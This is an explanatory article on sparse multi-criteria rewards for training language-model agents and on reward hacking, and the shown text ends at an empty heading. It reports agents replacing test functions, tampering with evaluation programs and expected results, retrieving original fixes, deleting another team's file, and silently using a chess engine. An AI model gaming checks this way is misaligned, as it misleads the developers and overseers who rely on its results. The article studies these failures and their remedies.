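# Sparse multi-criteria rewards for training AI agents, and reward hacking

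## What is a sparse multi-criteria reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. A sparse multi-criteria reward is a scoring rule that checks a finished piece of work against several requirements, usually marks each one as met or not met, and combines the marks into a single number that the system receives at the end. Developers use such rewards to train language models, including agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The simpler alternative is a pass/fail reward, which is 1 if a single final check succeeds and 0 otherwise.

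### Policy, rollout and reward

The policy is the agent's current way of choosing what to do. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In an agent's rollout, the model's outputs, such as a command to run, alternate with whatever the environment returns, such as an error message.

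A reward means little in isolation. Success on a task that the policy always solves calls for no change, while success on a task that it nearly always fails is worth learning from. Older methods handle this by training a second model to predict the reward and comparing the result with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares rollouts with one another. For each task, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the policy (64 in the original experiments on mathematics) and scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then computes an advantage for each rollout:

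$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. Training raises the probability of those tokens if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. Two other terms keep each update small and the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose a group has eight rollouts, of which two score 1 and six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. Some researchers propose leaving out the division, but that weakens the signal from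 hard questions with only a few correct answers. If all the rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes.

### Two senses of "sparse"

Researchers use the word "sparse" in two ways, one of which concerns timing. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a single reward when the interaction ends. The last token of the rollout gets this reward, and every earlier token gets zero. The opposite would be to reward each step, which *DeepSeekMath* also tried, using a second model to score every step of the reasoning.

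In the other sense, a reward is sparse if it is zero on most rollouts. *HPO* (2026) studies this situation, where successes are so rare that only a small fraction of the sampled responses score above the group's mean. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, a reward that matches the true measure of performance, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is often hard to learn from, so experts usually replace it with a denser one that they find by trial and error.

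The scoring rule alone determines the timing of a reward, but its frequency also depends on the policy and the task, so the same rule can be sparse on one task and not on another. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares puzzles under one such rule, training video models with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward was informative enough to learn from on mazes, which the model already solved fairly often before training. It gave little useful signal on FlowFree and Sokoban, two harder puzzle games where the initial success rate was close to zero.

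A reward with many criteria can be sparse in timing without being sparse in frequency. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of instruction following in which each prompt comes with 10 to 40 criteria. On the test's June 2026 leaderboard, the strongest model met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, and five of the 18 models did so on fewer than 5%. A reward given only for meeting every criterion would therefore be zero on most attempts, and on nearly all attempts by the weaker models. If each criterion is scored separately, a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria earns more than one that meets 15, and the model can learn from the difference. With either kind of scoring, the reward comes once, after the response is complete.

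A "dense" reward can mean one that is often nonzero or one that arrives throughout the task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls a reward of this kind "dense", which is correct in the first sense but not the second, because the reward scores only the finished text.

### Rubrics, verifiers and judges

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the criteria in a rubric for language models should be explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking.

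Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards for medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own list of criteria, each criterion has a weight, and each scores 0 or 1. The pass/fail reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Language models wrote the rubrics, about 20,000 for each field, working from reference answers. One of the science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The reference answer is a single sentence (ethanol), and the rubric, slightly condensed, has seven items:

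| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 5 |
| Explains this by contrasting polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 5 |
| Discusses the role of solubility constants | Important | 4 |
| Explains, with an example, how "immulcifiers" affect solubility | Important | 4 |
| Analyses the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents | Important | 4 |
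| Adds further examples or detail | Optional | 2 |
| Does not apply the constants for ionic compounds to a covalent acid | Pitfall | −1 |

The question contained the nonword "immulcifiers", presumably a slip for "emulsifiers", and the model that wrote the rubric copied it into a criterion with nearly as much weight as the right answer. For the version of the reward that adds up separate marks, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the model's weights with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for a pitfall avoided. Turning a rubric into a reward takes two choices, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026): which criteria to check, and how to combine the verdicts into one number.

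*RubricHub* (2026) divides criteria into objective constraints that an ordinary program can check, such as format or word count, and qualities that need a language model as the grader, such as tone or depth of reasoning. A program that gives verdicts on criteria is a verifier, and a language model that does so is a judge. However, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) call their language-model graders "verifiers" in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

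A verifier applies its rule exactly, but the rule may cover very little of what matters. IFEval, a test of instruction following, uses programs to check 25 types of constraint, and Mehta and colleagues observe that a model can pass by writing nonsense that avoids, say, commas and the letter "c". A judge can read for meaning, but it makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models. On science questions, the small model GPT-4o-mini agreed with that vote on 75.8% of the criteria. Most of its errors were too lenient, and in 19.8% of cases it gave credit that the majority refused. GPT-5 agreed on 93.0%. These figures measure agreement with other models, which can also be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in even advanced models' verdicts on the longer research and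 coding tasks that agents do.

Some developers use both a judge and a program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. A judge grades each prediction on five dimensions, and for part of the data a program also marks the prediction right or wrong. The judge's grades and the program's marks are combined at a ratio of nine to one, and the program's marks provide an objective check against gaming.

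### Reward hacking

Whatever does the checking, the reward that training maximises is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while doing worse at what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the total proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the same quantity under the true reward, which would score exactly what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

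$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the reverse, so the proxy is hackable with respect to the owner's true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and omits only the kitchen is still incomplete, but a policy that scores higher on it never leaves the owner worse off.

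The definition is strict because one reversed pair anywhere in the set makes a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, every proxy is hackable when the set includes all stochastic policies. Even if a proxy is hackable, training may never move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where training does shift the policy towards outputs that score highly on the proxy and degrade the true objective.

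The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent circled an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. In terms of the definition, $\pi$ finishes the race and $\pi'$ circles the lagoon.

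DeepMind (2020) attributed the boat's failure to its reward not being sparse in timing, since points given along the way changed which strategy was best. Giving reward only at the end prevents this problem but leaves other ways to exploit the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes coding agents that are judged only by a final set of tests and pass by altering the tests or retrieving the original fix.

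### An example: adding a feature to a repository

An invented case will serve for comparing designs. A software agent must add a feature to a code repository, the collection of files that makes up a program. The feature might be an option to export records as a spreadsheet. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs commands, and finishes by writing a short report for the developer who asked for the work. Four checks then follow, each with a score of 0 or 1:

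- **N**, the new feature works. A verifier runs tests written for the feature, which fail before the agent starts.
- **E**, the existing tests still pass. A verifier runs the repository's own test suite.
- **S**, the change is short. A verifier counts the changed lines and compares the total with a fixed limit.
- **H**, the final report is truthful. A judge compares the report with the record of what the agent did.

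The first two criteria, N and E, have real counterparts. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a benchmark built from real software issues, runs each project's tests before and after the accepted fix. Tests that go from failing to passing show that the fix resolves the issue, as N does for the feature. Tests that pass both times show that the fix broke nothing else, as E does. H differs from the other three criteria because an agent can fail the task and still satisfy H by admitting the failure.

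All four scores arrive after the agent has stopped, so any reward built from them is sparse in timing. How the designer combines them determines whether it is also sparse in frequency. An agent that leaves the code unchanged already meets E and S, so a reward that adds up the scores will seldom be zero, while one given only when all four criteria are met may be zero for a long time. The four criteria also don't cover everything the designer wants, which is a change that the project's maintainers would be glad to keep.

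Designers of such a reward have to weigh three aims in every choice. The first is measurability: a verifier or a judge must be able to decide each criterion consistently and with little effort, which is easy for S and hard for H. The second is resistance to gaming, which means that the policy cannot collect the reward without doing the work. The third is learning speed, which requires rewards to differ often enough between rollouts for training to make progress. *The Verification Horizon* finds a similar tension among scalability, faithfulness to intent and robustness, and argues that most existing approaches achieve only two of them: unit tests scale and are fairly robust but check only a small part of the intent, judges scale and are faithful but can be exploited, and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too few. Learning speed, which is not among those three, also conflicts with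 the other aims. Yang and colleagues consider sparse rewards harder to hack because there are fewer ways to exploit them, but also harder to learn from because they carry less information; each component that a designer adds to speed up learning gives the policy something new to exploit.

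## Why does a single pass/fail signal get gamed?

Suppose the agent adding the spreadsheet export is rewarded only for passing criterion N, the tests for the new feature. In one rollout, it writes an export function that works. In another, it writes code that returns the outputs the tests check for but would fail on real records. Both rollouts earn 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, and training reinforces the fake solution as strongly as the real one.

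The problem is worse because fakes are often easier to produce than solutions. To write a working export, the agent has to understand the repository, and most attempts fail, whereas a fake only has to reproduce the expected outputs. Attempts at faking therefore pass more often, and faking becomes more common with each update. This effect is strongest on tasks that the agent cannot yet do. If no rollout in a group solves the task and one fakes it, the fake is the only one that passes, so training reinforces it more strongly. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since training moves the policy towards whatever passes most often.

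### How a rare shortcut takes over

A hypothetical example shows roughly how quickly this can happen. An agent can attempt a task in two ways. The honest method passes the check 20% of the time, and every pass is a real solution. The shortcut passes 90% of the time but never solves the task. At the start of training, the agent uses the shortcut in 1% of rollouts.

A simple model of training is the multiplicative-weights rule. At each update, it multiplies a method's share of the rollouts by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the method's average reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, here 0.1. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio between the two shares. If $p_t$ is the shortcut's share after $t$ updates, then

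$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.1\,(0.9-0.2)\,t} = \frac{e^{0.07t}}{99}.$$

The two methods are equally common when $e^{0.07t} = 99$, which gives $t = \ln 99 / 0.07$, or about 66 updates.

| Updates | Rollouts using the shortcut | Rollouts that pass | Rollouts that solve the task | Passes that are real solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 96% |
| 33 | 9% | 26.5% | 18.2% | 69% |
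| 66 | 51% | 55.4% | 9.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 92% | 84.2% | 1.7% | 2% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady improvement. One who inspects the passing rollouts before training finds that 96% are genuine and may reasonably decide to trust the check. But the policy then changes over 100 updates while the check stays the same.

A shortcut that the policy never tries cannot spread, but one that starts at 0.01% of rollouts, a hundred times rarer, still reaches the crossover after about 132 updates, only twice as late. The gap between the pass rates matters much more than how rare the shortcut is at the start. If the honest method passes 80% of the time, the crossover takes about 460 updates, and if it passes more than 90% of the time, the shortcut disappears. The model holds the honest method's pass rate fixed, whereas real training also improves honest work, so in practice the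 outcome depends on whether honest work improves enough before the shortcut takes over.

### Experiments with planted loopholes

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, produced a takeover of this kind in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model was trained with GRPO on programming puzzles and earned a reward when its code passed the tests, plus a little for correct formatting. The set-up had a deliberate flaw that let code in the model's answer replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but did not mention the flaw.

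Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 updates. After 200 updates, 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the loophole accounts for the behaviour. In some runs, the model at first solved problems while replacing the tests, but later gave wrong answers and still replaced the tests. One would expect this from a pass/fail reward, because once replacing the tests guarantees a pass, solving the problem adds no reward and the skill can decay.

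The benchmark then tested three remedies. The first was a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, whenever a monitor flagged a hack. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0%, and the model solved more puzzles than one trained without the loophole. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one run in three, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Discarding the flagged rollouts instead of penalising them worked slightly less well, even with a perfect monitor. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, means inviting the model to exploit the tests during training and removing the invitation afterwards. It gave modest protection that varied widely from run to run.

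*Steering RL Training* attributes one of the failures to an insufficient penalty. Training still reinforces a hack if the average reward of the hacking rollouts, penalties included, exceeds the average reward of all rollouts. Suppose that, in the invented case, a monitor catches 70% of the shortcuts and cancels their reward. The shortcut's average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.27, still above the honest method's 0.2. The shortcut still takes over, but after about 656 updates instead of 66. For the honest method to take over instead, the monitor has to catch more than about 78% of the shortcuts.

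Other models have been slower to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed verifier, and the difference between its score and a secure verifier's score indicated hacking. When Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on the problems, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of the difference came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifiers missed. The models were slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

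EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In *Steering RL Training* they did not need to, because the same exploit worked on every problem. With 26 exploits, each one probably starts out rarer and is reinforced mainly by its own successes, so hacking would take over more slowly.

EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, a larger Qwen 3 model and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so the models differed more in their tendency to cheat than in their ability. How much a model exploits a flawed check also depends on what it learned before.

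### Flaws in real tests

The researchers supplied the loopholes in both of those experiments. Tests from ordinary software projects also have flaws, and *The Verification Horizon* describes how those flaws get into training data. The Qwen team's pipeline collects accepted changes from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and splits each change into a fix and a set of tests. A task qualifies if the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This shows that the tests can distinguish the original fix from no fix, but not that they match the instructions the agent receives.

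Some of the instructions were only a few words long, or referred to a private discussion that the agent could not read. Some of the tests checked something unrelated to the stated task, or expected a spelling mistake from the original code. When tests don't match the instructions, training can reinforce a wrong solution that passes or discourage a correct one that fails. If correct solutions fail, a shortcut may be the only reliable way to earn the reward.

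To find such tasks, the team built a judge agent that explores the repository and reads the tests. On human-labelled tasks, its best F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was about 95 out of 100 for recognising clear instructions and 81 for recognising tests that matched them. Bad tasks were much more common among those that a Qwen model never solved, so a success rate of zero does not always mean that a task is hard.

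A model the team trained only on tasks that had passed this filter did better than a model trained without the filter on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on a third, SWE-bench Verified. The experiment is good evidence that cleaner tasks teach more, but it does not measure whether they reduce cheating, and the benchmarks are themselves scored by tests.

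Even a well-matched test suite examines only the final state of the code, not how the agent arrived at it. The Qwen team therefore reviewed the full record of each rollout by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, and compared the pass rates of rollouts with different kinds of suspect behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
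| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the change to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team had already closed the obvious loopholes, for example by removing later changes from each repository's history and cutting off network access where the task did not need it. That may be why most of these behaviours have below-average pass rates. Retrieving the original solution is the clear exception, and by the logic of the invented case, training is most likely to make that behaviour more common. But the figures are only weak correlations. Agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing, which would lower tampering's pass rate whether or not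 it works.

A training experiment with another version of Qwen-Turbo gives stronger evidence. One model trained on the test results alone. For the other, a monitor read the record of each rollout and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut, and a reviewing agent regularly added new shortcuts to the list. Averaged over the three SWE-bench variants, the results were:

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
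|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

The model trained on the tests alone passed more often but did less legitimate work. If passing without a shortcut stands in for the true reward, this is the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition, with the proxy reward higher and the true reward lower. Late in the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while legitimate performance fell sharply. The experiment's main weakness is that the monitor both set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so a shortcut it missed would count as legitimate work. A held-out measure, one that training never rewards, would make the comparison more convincing.

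### How often current agents cheat

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups that build training tasks, for the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. One founder said that checking whether a grader can be hacked takes "many many iterations". A researcher pointed out that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but those with better engineering decisions earn no extra reward.

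The way interviewees choose tasks may make this problem worse. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, so it has something to learn from, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. This makes sense for learning, but it also concentrates training on tasks where honest work seldom passes, which is where a shortcut has the greatest advantage.

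Cheating rates vary widely between finished models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal by crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

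The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but we can learn little from it about the design of rewards, because the tracker measures finished models, which differ in much besides the rewards they trained on. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a different set of tasks with tools, the rates for 13 leading models ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

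An agent can also cheat without further training if it knows how its work will be accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. If agents share their work during training, a shortcut might therefore start out in far more than 1% of rollouts.

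### Requirements that nobody stated

Some apparent cheating may come from ambiguity in the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the evaluation would measure "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. Astra could access Stockfish, a leading chess program, and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned Stockfish in its final output.

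Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid using Stockfish, and a win was still the only result that scored. Astra played five games without using the program and lost them all. In another version of the prompt, Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", and Astra used the program in one of ten games.

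Since Astra gave up the points once the requirement was explicit, it was not simply maximising the score. The designer had wanted the model to win by its own thinking but had stated only part of that. On this reading, the first 20 games are weaker evidence of a willingness to break rules than they seem, though Astra's silence about Stockfish fits the innocent explanation less well. The evidence comes from only one model, one task and a few games, and Hoang chose the wordings for the ten-game trials from 41 candidates. Brendan Long, commenting on the post, objected that searching for a wording this way does not help in practice. A user needs to know before giving an instruction that the model will do what was meant, and cannot try dozens of phrasings to find one that works.

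Even when the prompt states the requirement, an agent may still fall short of it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models on small grid worlds written out as text, including a boat race where an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth instead of completing laps. Without a stated goal, one Qwen model scored −9 on the hidden measure of real progress. When the prompt told it to complete laps, it scored 22. A related model that reasons before it acts scored 48 without being told the goal. The first model's low score thus reflected both the ambiguity of the task and the model's limited ability to work out the task and carry it out.

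Explanation seems to help less during training than it did in the chess games. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, the prompt explained that the test function checks the answer and raises an error if any case fails. The model still learned to replace the function, though in about 21% of answers instead of 79%. The size of this reduction is uncertain because there was only one run. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the grid worlds' visible rewards, and the gap between visible and hidden reward widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they discovered the intended one. The grid worlds give rewards along the way, so these results apply to proxy rewards in general, not pass/fail rewards in particular.

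### When a single check is enough

There is still a good case for pass/fail rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that these rewards leave fewer ways to cheat. They also avoid a problem with rewarding intermediate steps, which can teach a language model to imitate careful reasoning, for example by inserting logical connectives, without actually reasoning. A pass/fail reward also leaves the policy free to find methods the designer did not think of. The survey's example is "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play.

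Rewarding only wins was nearly perfect for AlphaGo because almost nothing separated the check from the goal. The designers wanted a program that wins at Go, the rules determine who has won, and the program could act only by placing stones. Hoang's chess task also rewarded only wins, but that reward was badly incomplete because the goal was to measure the model's own play and the model could use a computer.

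The number of components in a reward is a poor guide to the number of ways to cheat. The seven suspect behaviours in the Qwen team's review and the 26 types of exploit in EleutherAI's collection all concern verifiers that pass or fail a piece of code. The risk of gaming depends on how many kinds of rollout can pass without reaching the goal, and on whether training finds them. Yang and colleagues warn that adding a separately rewarded component may create more ways to cheat. Requiring rollouts to pass an additional check can't add any and may remove some, as long as the original check stays intact.

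A single check therefore works well when every way the policy could pass it amounts to doing the task, and when honest attempts pass often enough to compete. Otherwise the signal is vulnerable to gaming and slow to learn from. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem may be close to ideal if the designer wants only the answer. If the designer also wants sound reasoning, a lucky guess still earns full reward, and Yang and colleagues caution that coarse rewards can leave models right for the wrong reasons. Similarly, even flawless tests of the new spreadsheet export feature would cover only N, and an agent could pass them all while breaking other features, rewriting half the repository or misdescribing its work to the developer.

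## What happens to qualities that no criterion measures?

If a single check misses most of what the designer wants, the obvious remedy is to add more checks. Wang and colleagues make the general case for this in their survey of reward hacking. Designers care about many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. Because a reward compresses these into one number, very different pieces of work get the same score. Scoring several qualities separately breaks such ties, which the survey says "systematically narrows the mathematical loopholes available to an optimizing policy".

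The repository example partly supports this, since adding E to N distinguishes changes that break other features from changes that don't. But a clear, well-placed change and one that no maintainer could follow still get the same marks on all four checks. Whether a longer list of checks can fix this depends on how training affects the qualities it still omits.

### Paying for part of a job

Economists studied this problem first. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of the output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

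A small example with invented numbers shows how the model works. A teacher spends $b$ hours a day on basic skills, which the school can measure, and $h$ hours on higher-order thinking, which it cannot. The teacher willingly works eight hours for a fixed salary and has no preference between the two tasks. Each hour beyond eight is more unwelcome than the last, so working $b+h$ hours has a personal cost of $(b+h-8)^2/2$. Students need both kinds of teaching, so the value to the school is $b \times h$.

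Under a fixed salary, the school asks for four hours each of basic skills and thinking, and the value is 16. Suppose it adds a bonus of 1 for every hour of basic skills. Moving an hour from thinking to basic skills earns the bonus and adds no work, so $h$ falls to zero. The teacher also works longer, until the burden of an extra hour equals the bonus, which gives $b = 9$. Measured work has more than doubled, but the value has dropped to $9 \times 0 = 0$. Even a bonus of 0.01 would drive $h$ to zero, so the school does best with no bonus, even though it can measure basic skills perfectly.

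This extreme result needs three assumptions: the two tasks draw on the same pool of effort, the teacher does some work without a bonus, and the unmeasured task is essential. If the tasks compete less directly, a weak bonus is best. When measurement is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus $\alpha$ reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, and $d$ is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 10 an hour and $d$ is 0.5, the best bonus is 5. If the two tasks help each other, $d$ is negative and the bonus should exceed 10.

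For a language model, the counterpart of unpaid work is whatever it already does well before this training, such as keeping answers short. The agent in the economic model knows the pay scheme and chooses the best response immediately. A limited training run moves the policy only part of the way, and may leave unrewarded habits unchanged. The economic model therefore shows that what matters is how much unrewarded quality each gain in reward displaces, but a designer cannot use it to determine that amount.

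### Optimising an incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when optimisation never stops. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, more of each is better, and limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can take resources from it to raise one that the proxy includes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

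Their main theorem is that the person's true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. This requires that some omitted attribute can fall low enough and that the machine pushes the proxy to its upper limit. It also requires, roughly, that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, typically because every attribute has diminishing returns.

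Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and zero as the lowest value of each attribute, one possible course is:

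| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Adding diversity to the proxy raises the final utility to 17.3, which is above the starting utility but below the maximum of 20. The longer list helps here, though it is still incomplete, because well-being, the omitted attribute, cannot fall below zero. If well-being could fall much further, as the theorem requires, the longer list would also end in a loss.

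A designer who stopped training at the middle row would have gained, so we can conclude little from the theorem about limited training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small gains in the proxy are real gains if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the moment and the machine wastes no resources. The designer can then revise the proxy and continue. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes untouched, every gain is real. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as humans, and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy still exists.

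### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask how optimisation ends. In the cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues, no such change is possible with the proxy that omits only the kitchen, as long as the robot follows fixed plans. It becomes possible if the robot can also act at random. If each room is worth 1, a policy that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A second policy that always cleans the attic, cleans the bedroom one time in ten and never cleans the kitchen earns 1.1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and nearly halves the true reward.

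"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof relies on a policy's average reward being linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. If the two rewards disagree about relative value, slightly adjusting those frequencies can almost always produce a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Language models are stochastic policies because they choose their words at random. A rubric with 40 criteria is therefore hackable in this strict sense, as is one with four, unless it ranks policies perfectly. The result still holds when only policies that score near the top of the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

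If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some safe proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition, roughly that the policies differ in more than one way. A training run passes through a finite number of policies, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and the theorem does not imply that any particular rubric is safe on them. The impossibility result does not make harm certain either, because training may never reach a reversal, and the result counts even a negligible loss of true reward as one.

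### A judge that gives credit too easily

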